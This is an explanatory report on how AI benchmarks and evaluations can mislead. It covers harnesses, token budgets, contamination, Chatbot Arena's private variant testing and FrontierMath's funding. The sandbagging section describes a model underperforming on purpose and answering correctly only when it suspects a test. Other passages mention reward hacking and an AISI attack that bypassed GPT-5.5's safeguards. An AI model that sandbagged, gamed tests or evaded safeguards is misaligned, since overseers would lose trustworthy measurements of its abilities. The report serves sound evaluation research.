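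Critics have also questioned why METR uses an exponential trend. In its first paper, an exponential fitted the horizons of models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. An exponential is a reasonable description of past growth, but the early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost identical, so the fit is weak evidence of how long the growth will continue.

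### Clean tasks and real work

For employers, the most important objection is that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the horizons expected for the same models were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The expected horizons come from an extrapolation that converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, not from METR's measurements, so some of the gap may be due to the conversion.

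METR acknowledges on its method page that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, because most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. In METR's first paper, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, they succeeded much less often when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Code that passes every test can still be too poorly organized or documented for a colleague to use.

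Other evaluators have found a similar gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the organization's standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were then the two highest models on Epoch AI's own capability index. Training is a likely cause, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, and METR built its original suite from tasks of that kind. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in several measures of capability was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

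## How tools, setup and budget change a measured score

METR chose the harnesses and token limits for its time-horizon measurements, and other choices might have produced different numbers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 29, 2026) advises outside evaluators to decide what claim they want to support and then choose a harness to suit it.

### Three kinds of claim

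A capability claim describes the best performance testers can get from a system, so testing it requires the strongest harness, tools and budget that a skilled user could reasonably provide. If a model fails because the harness discarded its notes, the failure is weak evidence about the model itself.

A controlled comparison shows which of two systems does better with the same tasks, scoring and budget. The harness must also be the same, unless the testers choose a fixed set of harnesses in advance. Suppose model A scores 60% with its developer's harness and 40% with a shared one, while model B scores 50% with its developer's harness and 45% with the shared one. A is more capable under strong elicitation, but B does better in the controlled comparison on the shared harness.

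To measure how well safeguards withstand misuse, testers need the best attack a realistic opponent could mount, because simpler attacks test only the model's resistance to simpler attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found an attack that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. Its testers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that reapplied the attack throughout a conversation.

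### How much the harness matters

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project at Princeton University, had tested models on it with a standard harness called CORE-Agent. In late 2025 Nicholas Carlini submitted runs that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. HAL's results page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives the scores and costs:

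| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2%, $169 | 77.8%, $87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1%, $412 | 42.2%, $332 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4%, $92 | 62.2%, $68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3%, $100 | 46.7%, $66 |

Opus 4.5 nearly doubled its score at about half the cost, and went from trailing Opus 4.1 to leading it by a wide margin. The percentages imply a test of 45 tasks, and each figure comes from one run. Opus 4.1's loss of four tasks could therefore be chance, but Opus 4.5's gain of 16 is too large to be chance. HAL's announcement, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, offers two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

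A harness also determines what a model remembers. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives players no instructions and scores them on how few actions they need compared with people. The official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction, which condenses earlier context into a summary, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports in the playbook that GPT-5.5 had also done better with compaction in the company's simulated hacking exercises.

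ARC Prize later made a similar comparison itself in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while a second harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 with the standard harness and 98.6% for $17,332 with the second. At low effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%, respectively. The effort setting hardly mattered with the second harness, but someone who saw only the standard results would conclude that Astra needs a lot of reasoning to play these games.

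Tools can change what a score measures. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, the model wrote maze solvers, planners and other small programs for particular games. The human players had no such tools, so the foundation treats those results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

A developer's harness does not always improve a model's score. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two products with METR's own, more general harnesses. Opus 4.5 did about equally well with Claude Code and with ReAct, a basic agent loop, and Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of resamples of the data. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's Triframe harness in only 14.5% of resamples. Neither difference was statistically significant. People usually check on these products as they work, but METR's tests run unattended. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended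 a run by offering further help when no user was there to reply. Opus 4.5 gained much more from Claude Code on CORE-Bench, so the value of a harness seems to depend on the tasks and on the harness it replaces.

Broader surveys also give mixed results on how much the harness matters. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) finds that scores on the public leaderboard for the coding benchmark SWE-bench typically span 15.6 percentage points when one model is run with different harnesses, 12.0 when one harness is run with different models, and 5.4 when the same pair is submitted repeatedly. These figures come from whatever pairs people chose to submit, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which scores spanned only 4.9 points across five harnesses and 16.8 across twelve models. It also cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal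 connection to a benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so some apparent differences between harnesses may come from how carefully testers set them up.

The choice of harness can also change how models rank. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely different harnesses agree on the ranking. Agreement ranges from 0.151 on a web-browsing benchmark, where a change of harness can substantially reorder the models, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The lower figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The paper recommends using several harnesses when the aim is to compare the models themselves.

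### How much the budget matters

The clearest evidence on budgets comes from hacking tests. In AISI's multi-step exercises, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. The typical gain was presumably smaller.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes separate experiments with the security company Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates increased roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

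$$p(b) \approx p(b_0) + k\,\log_2\frac{b}{b_0}$$

Here $p$ is the success rate, $b$ is the token budget, $b_0$ is a starting budget and $k$ is the gain from each doubling. If $k$ were 5 percentage points, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens would add about 17 points, and increasing the budget to a total of 1 billion would add about another 17. The formula must fail at some large enough budget, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

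Older models gained less from the extra tokens because they tended to get stuck early. A token limit that was high enough for them can therefore understate how much newer models have improved. At 50 million tokens, an average run cost AISI only about $10, but the total cost rises quickly when testers need many tasks and several attempts at each.

These results may not carry over to other kinds of work. When METR raised Opus 4.5's token limit in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, its preliminary estimate of the model's time horizon barely changed.

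Extra attempts also raise scores. OpenAI reports in GPT-5.5's system card that the model succeeded at AISI's expert-level hacking tasks 66.7% of the time with one attempt and 90.5% with five. In its own hacking exercises, OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if any of 16 trials succeeds. If trials were independent, a model with a 5% chance of success in each would pass $1-0.95^{16}\approx56\%$ of the time.

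### When a score is only a lower bound

Let $p(h,b)$ be a system's true success rate with harness $h$ and budget $b$. Its capability within a maximum budget $B$ is the best rate that any available harness could achieve:

$$C(B)=\max_{h,\;b\le B}p(h,b)\;\ge\;p(h_0,b_0)$$

Testers can try only a few combinations of harness and budget, so the score they report for harness $h_0$ and budget $b_0$ may be well below the model's best. If performance is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is clearly only a lower bound. OpenAI asks evaluators to say so in that case, and to describe the score as performance under a particular harness and budget.

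A flat curve is stronger evidence that testers are near the model's maximum score, but only for the harness they used. To argue that the model can't do much better, they would also need to try several serious harnesses and check for refusals. Even then, someone might later find a better setup.

The lower bound also depends on the successes being real. Reward hacking, leaked answers or luck in a small sample can push a score above the model's actual ability. Lower bounds also don't establish which of two models is more capable. If one model can do at least 40% of the tasks and another at least 30%, the second may still be able to do more.

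Evaluators sometimes accept a low estimate for good reason. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it calculates time horizons for hacking, because without the limit the best models succeed too often for the calculation to work. The results understate what the models can do but remain comparable.

### The cost of a success

A success rate is easier to interpret alongside what each attempt costs. Irregular's measure, cost per success, divides the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost per success is

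$$\frac{c}{p}=\frac{\$20}{0.05}=\$400$$

At a 5% success rate and $20 per attempt, each success costs an average of $400, which could be a trivial expense for a criminal trying to break into a company. If attempts are independent, 20 of them will all fail about 36% of the time, and a 90% chance of at least one success takes 45 attempts, or $900. The user must also be able to tell which attempt worked, which is usually easy in hacking but much harder with a legal opinion, for example.

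Giving each attempt more money can raise or lower the cost per success, as these invented figures show:

| Cost of one attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.5% | $1,000 |
| $20 | 5% | $400 |
| $60 | 20% | $300 |
| $200 | 25% | $800 |

AISI and Irregular found in their own data that the cost per success falls and then rises as the token budget grows. If the budget is too small, the model runs out of tokens before it can finish, and if it is too large, money is spent on attempts that have already gone wrong. They suggest using the point where the cost per success is lowest to choose a budget, though the success rate there may be well below the highest the model can reach.

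An average success rate can also hide differences between tasks. An overall rate of 5% could mean 10% on half the tasks and zero on the rest. At $20 an attempt, each success on the first half would cost $200 on average, and paying for more attempts would not solve any of the others.

### Refusals, contamination and broken tasks

Besides reward hacking, OpenAI lists four problems that can make a score misleading: refusals, contamination, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. Refusals are the easiest to spot. To limit them, OpenAI gave AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation a version of GPT-5.5 that refused less often, along with a version representative of the public release. OpenAI wants reports to state how many samples were affected by refusals.

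Contamination means that the answers were in a model's training data or that the model can look them up during the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to question three models about a popular set of 500 coding tasks. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions. Because GPT-5 had access to those solutions, OpenAI checked for cases in which GPT-5 had revealed too much. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that wasn't in the problem statement, and the model's reasoning included information about that parameter from the software's later history.

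Broken tasks can lower a score when their tests reject correct work. OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and 59.4% had serious flaws. In one, the tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned. The flawed tasks found make up about 16% of the benchmark, but the true share could be higher because the audit left out the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

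OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken too. Yet the best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so the top model must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks. One likely reason is that some tests accepted incomplete work, which means broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them.

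Flaws in a benchmark matter more as models improve. When HAL's researchers built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored about 20%, and few people would have noticed a handful of grading errors. Correcting those errors and removing one impossible task raised Opus 4.5's score with Claude Code from 78% to 95%.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by giving it a reason to score below 50%, suggesting that a high score might lead developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 still got 99.6% right.

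This result is less reassuring because the model often suspected a test of its behavior. Its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs of this in 52% of samples with the incentive and 0% without it, so the incentive probably gave the test away. A model could hide a tendency to underperform by answering correctly when it noticed such a test.

The other 48% of samples are somewhat reassuring, because GPT-5.5 would have got more than 99% of them right even if they contained every wrong answer. But a model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra voiced more awareness of being tested than GPT-5.6 Sol did, although it writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models. Apollo concluded that this made its tests of Astra less informative.

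### What OpenAI wants reports to include

Where security and confidentiality allow, OpenAI says a report on an AI agent should cover six things:

- **The claim:** whether the test compares systems, estimates a capability ceiling or tests safeguards.
- **The content:** enough about the tasks for readers to understand what skills or behavior they test.
- **The system:** the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards.
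- **The budget:** turns, tokens, attempts, elapsed time and cost, with expected cost per success where it applies.
- **The elicitation:** how testers drew out the result, and how closely the test matches the broader claim.
- **The validity checks:** how testers looked for the problems described above, and how confirmed cases changed the score.

Surprisingly, none of the six calls for a margin of error. Without one, readers can't tell whether switching to a new harness changed a score by more than rerunning the old harness would have.

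### OpenAI's harness or a common one

OpenAI has an obvious interest in how others test its models, and its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents the playbook as a foundation for industry standards. The company asks evaluators to run its models through Codex at least once, as a "common floor". That is sensible for a capability claim, because many users will have Codex. The playbook also suggests the open-source version of Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents. This is harder to defend because, although anyone can inspect the harness, OpenAI has optimized it for its own models. If developers tune models to their own harnesses, as HAL suggests they may, a comparison in Codex could favor OpenAI.

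The advice is only partly self-serving, because stronger elicitation makes a model look better on a leaderboard but can also reveal dangerous abilities that require stricter safeguards. ARC Prize's results for Astra support OpenAI's complaint about context settings, but METR's results for GPT-5 give little support to the idea that leaving out Codex understates a model's ability.

OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 result shows what can go wrong when a developer chooses the test conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Sol's 38.3% with OpenAI's settings alongside Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. Sol's score is from the public games, so it should be compared with the 13.3% Sol got on those games with the official harness, not with its 7.8% on the leaderboard. The comparison with Opus 5 therefore probably mixes different games as well as different harnesses.

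François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that testers may use general settings available to every customer, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but accepted this if the settings and costs are clear. A single harness can also be unfair, since it may suit one company's models better than another's. ARC Prize now allows both a standard harness and one with the developer's own context features, and labels the results separately.

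Reports also need to state budgets. The foundation's policy limits a run to $10,000, but the twelve results it published for Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each. Readers would need to know this when comparing Astra with a model that had to stay within the limit.

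## Selective reporting on Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath

ARC Prize ran its own tests of GPT-6 Astra, so readers did not have to rely on OpenAI for the scores. Outside tests can still mislead, because the developer may choose which version to enter, see the questions in advance or decide which results to publish. All three problems came up in disputes over Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath.

### How votes become ratings

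Chatbot Arena, launched in 2023, is a website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. A model's share of wins would be a poor basis for a ranking, because it depends on which opponents the model happened to face. The site uses the Bradley-Terry model instead:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

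$R_i$ and $R_j$ are the two models' ratings, on the scale used in chess. The ratings are the ones that make the actual votes most likely. A model rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of the time. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, then A should beat C 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists three assumptions behind this method. If model A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A must be stronger than C. Enough matches must link all the models, and each model's results must be an unbiased sample. A developer who tests several variants and publishes only the best result violates the last assumption.

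### Private tests of many variants

Singh and colleagues analyzed two million matches and 243 models. They found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test several unreleased variants at once under code names, without having to publish every score. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images.

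Arena, which runs the site, replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the system had room for. It also noted that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Cohere employs many of the paper's authors and competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses. Still, Arena promised to state in a future policy that everyone may test several variants, which suggests the earlier wording was unclear on this.

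### How much the best of 27 gains

Suppose a developer tests $N$ equally good variants and publishes only the highest score. The expected score is

$$E[\text{best}] = R + c_N\,\sigma$$

where $R$ is the variants' true rating, $\sigma$ is the standard error of each measured rating, and $c_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ random draws from a standard bell curve. For 27 variants $c_N$ is almost exactly 2, so the published score is on average two standard errors too high.

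When a model faces opponents of equal strength, one extra rating point raises its chance of winning by about 0.144 percentage points. Over $n$ votes, the standard error of its share of wins is $50/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points. Dividing this standard error by 0.144 converts it to rating points and gives $\sigma \approx 347/\sqrt{n}$, ignoring ties and any error in the opponents' ratings.

| Equal variants tested | Excess in standard errors | Excess with 1,000 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each |
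|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Arena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the last figure in the table. Singh and colleagues give much larger but inconsistent numbers from a simulation. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. Arena objects that the size of the effect depends on how widely the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. The objection is sound, and 100 points is far more than noise in the votes could produce.

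A dozen points can still matter because the models' scores are close together. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But choosing the better score is a problem because noise alone was enough to move a model several places.

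Variants usually differ in quality, which makes private testing easier to defend. If their true ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points and each received 3,000 votes, the highest-scoring of 27 would score about 42 points above the average. About 38 of those points would come from a higher true rating and 4 from luck. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. However, a competitor who enters only one variant doesn't get that help, and a higher true rating means only that the chosen variant tends to win more votes on this site.

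The part of a score that comes from lucky selection also shrinks as new votes come in. If a model had 3,000 votes when it was selected and gets another 3,000 afterwards, half of the excess disappears. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. That is an improvement, but if the 3,000 old votes still count, 60% of the excess remains when the label is removed. Using only fresh votes would remove all of it.

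Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. The plans in Arena's reply included neither. Arena said that it publishes scores only for publicly available models, but the programmer Simon Willison thought this did not address the paper's point. A developer who sees all the private scores first can release the variant that scored highest. Readers who knew that a model was the best of 27 could estimate how much to discount its rating, even without the individual scores.

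### Llama 4 and unequal access to data

Meta's 27 variants appeared just before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. One of these models, Maverick, quickly rose to second place, which puzzled users who had tried it and found it worse than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, this may be because Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", from the one it gave the public. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they can't say how much Meta gained from having many variants to choose from. The mismatch between versions was a separate problem that a larger sample of votes would not have fixed. With a prominent label giving the exact version, users would at least have known that the rank belonged to a model they could not download.

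Private testing also gives developers data. A developer that serves its own model to the site receives every prompt visitors send to that model, whereas one that relies on another company's servers may have to request the prompts and can get only 20% of them. Developers collect more prompts by testing more variants and by appearing in more matches. Google's and OpenAI's models each took part in up to 34% of a day's matches, compared with at most 3.3% for models from the startup Reka. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

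Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Another 8.9% went to 41 fully open-source models, whose developers publish more than the parameters. Arena disputes these estimates and puts the share of open models at 40.9%, which is close to the 38.6% total for the paper's two open categories.

Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data help by training versions of a model on the same amount of material with different shares of that data. Raising the share from zero to 70% lifted the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test modeled on the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result is not evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and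 the site's ratings, but that correlation comes from ordinary models and might not hold for one trained on this kind of data. The experiment shows that a developer could tune a model to such a test without improving it much on other tasks. Publishing each company's share of the data would let readers see who has that advantage, but the companies with more data would keep it.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

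A model's style has less influence on its score when problems have definite answers, as they do in FrontierMath. Epoch AI introduced this benchmark in November 2024 with original, unpublished mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved just over 25% of them, while other models solved less than 2%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*).

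A month later, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI would hold back for independent tests. Epoch AI was still finalizing that set, so it had not been ready when OpenAI announced o3's score. The contract let Epoch AI test any model and publish the results, but Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor. Epoch AI asked before the November launch and got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement.

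The contract let Epoch AI tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many did not know. One contractor complained on the forum LessWrong (*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*) that most contributors had probably expected the questions to stay private and only Epoch AI to run the test. Fortune (2025) reports that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. OpenAI denied using them to guide o3's development.

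Earlier disclosure would have let mathematicians decide whether to write problems for OpenAI, and readers in December would have known that the company announcing the record had the answers. This doesn't show that OpenAI misused the answers, but outsiders had no way to check a verbal promise not to.

### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI's own test put its FrontierMath score at about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported in December. The higher score came from what OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had called "aggressive test-time compute settings" (Gülen, 2025). OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December that matched Epoch AI's, but most people remembered the 25%.

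OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was also a different model from the preview the foundation had tested in December. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimized the released model more for real-world use and speed, according to Dataconomy (2025). In ARC Prize's tests, removing a limit on computing power raised the preview's score on the foundation's first puzzle benchmark from 76% to 88%.

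Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also suggests that OpenAI may have used a better harness and may have tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. The gap is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The new problems probably don't explain all of it either. OpenAI's score of about a quarter would be 45 of 180 problems, and Epoch AI's score of about a tenth is 29 of 290. If the larger set kept nearly all the old problems, the same model under the same conditions should have solved well over 29, even if it failed every new one.

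Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each of the remaining causes contributed to the gap. Stating the model version, computing budget and problem set next to the 25% score would have warned customers that it might not apply to the product they could buy.

### Whether seeing the problems helped

The held-back problems allow a rough test of whether access gave later OpenAI models an advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the model's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its scores on the rest. Tiers 1–3 are the original benchmark, and Tier 4 is a later set of research-level problems.

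| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. GPT-5.2 Pro had also done much better on the held-back Tier 4 problems, solving 10 of 20 compared with 5 of the 28 others. These results are mildly reassuring, but the samples are small. On Tiers 1–3 the gap has a margin of error of about ±15 points, so the test could easily miss a moderate advantage. The held-back problems may also be easier or harder than the others.

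### FrontierMath in late 2026

Epoch AI now states OpenAI's funding and access on the FrontierMath pages. It also discloses payments for individual tests. When xAI paid for an evaluation of Grok 4 in 2025, Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and published the Tier 4 score of 2%.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Bogaart and colleagues report that the ranking of models stayed similar but all scores rose, with Claude Fable 5 reaching 88% on Tier 4. By September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* was reporting 97.6% for the model of that name, or 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI's table has footnotes on the settings of several other tests, but the FrontierMath row has no footnote disclosing that the company paid for the benchmark. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which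 draws on Epoch AI's data, lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 100%, so the test can no longer distinguish between the best models.

Its successors use problems that nobody had solved when Epoch AI chose them, so there are no answers for a sponsor to see. Epoch AI alone owns one of them, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which launched in July 2026. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, anyone can buy the programs that check solutions, though OpenAI was the only buyer at launch. A buyer can test as many candidate solutions as it likes, so the number of attempts still matters when a company announces a success.

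Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows how to report those attempts. The benchmark has 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and each model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and varied setups, and the total rose to five. It published the extra results separately, with the number of attempts and the cost. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Every successful attempt at the three additional problems cost more than $300, so none would have fit within the official budget. Without those details, readers could have taken five out of 68 as a score of 7%, more than double the official one.

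## What METR could see and publish inside AI companies

Epoch AI could publish the cost of its attempts at the Erdős problems because it ran them itself. Anyone who wants to know what a company's unreleased models can do, or how fast its research is moving, has to ask the company for the evidence and usually for permission to publish it. METR did several projects of this kind with AI companies in 2026, including the three in the table below. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for this work. It accepts free access and tokens.

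| | GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | Pilot Frontier Risk Report | Assessment at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Date | Published June 26 | February 16 to March 16 | August 12 to October 29 |
| Access | The model, its written reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | Internal models, their written reasoning, non-public evidence | Internal data and about 15 interviews, but no use of unreleased models |
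| Company's control over publication | Approval of the whole post | Approval of non-public evidence; no veto, but a right to withdraw silently | Redaction of any non-public information |
| Payment | None | None | None, but free tokens |

### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol post

METR tested Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards), and the model's raw written reasoning. It also sent a guide to its Codex harness and updated answers to a questionnaire from the earlier pilot. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before METR could publish it.

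According to a footnote in METR (2026), METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI's review would check only for confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions or tone after the review. METR could freely publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

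This right mattered for Sol because METR had no robust time horizon for the model and relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. If those scores had pointed to a dangerous jump in capability, OpenAI could have stopped METR from saying so for as long as it kept the scores private.

### The pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a month-long exercise on the risk that AI agents inside a company might deliberately cause harm. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a page that collects METR's posts, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version. No company could veto the report, but any of them could withdraw without the public finding out.

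The companies' control over evidence seems to have done little harm. METR stated that, apart from cases it noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A company withdrawing silently could do more harm. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, readers would have seen a report on four companies without knowing that the results were unrepresentative, much as visitors to Chatbot Arena saw only the variants that developers chose to release. There is no sign that any company left, but under these terms a withdrawal would leave no public sign. METR could solve this by naming any company that leaves after seeing its private report, though fewer companies might then agree to take part.

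METR also admitted that its working relationships with the companies had shaped some of its choices.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the third engagement, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use among the evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own list, which also includes measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of its speedup, and forecasts of a future model's results.

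METR also used the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Public launch dates give an incomplete picture of progress inside the company, because staff can use a model for research long before its launch and some models are never released.

METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. The benchmark scores for those models therefore came from Anthropic, and METR could not rerun the tests with a different harness or budget.

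### How fast Anthropic's models were improving

METR's main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

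With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. The estimate is one slope divided by another, so it is sensitive to errors in the earlier slope. Suppose Anthropic's index had risen by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, for a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier pace had been 13.5 points, the ratio would be 1.4. METR suggests that its lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the earlier results were understated, 1.9 would be too high. METR also noted that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later increase.

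The internal models strengthened the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Newer internal models made that reading less plausible and raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic report to 1.9.

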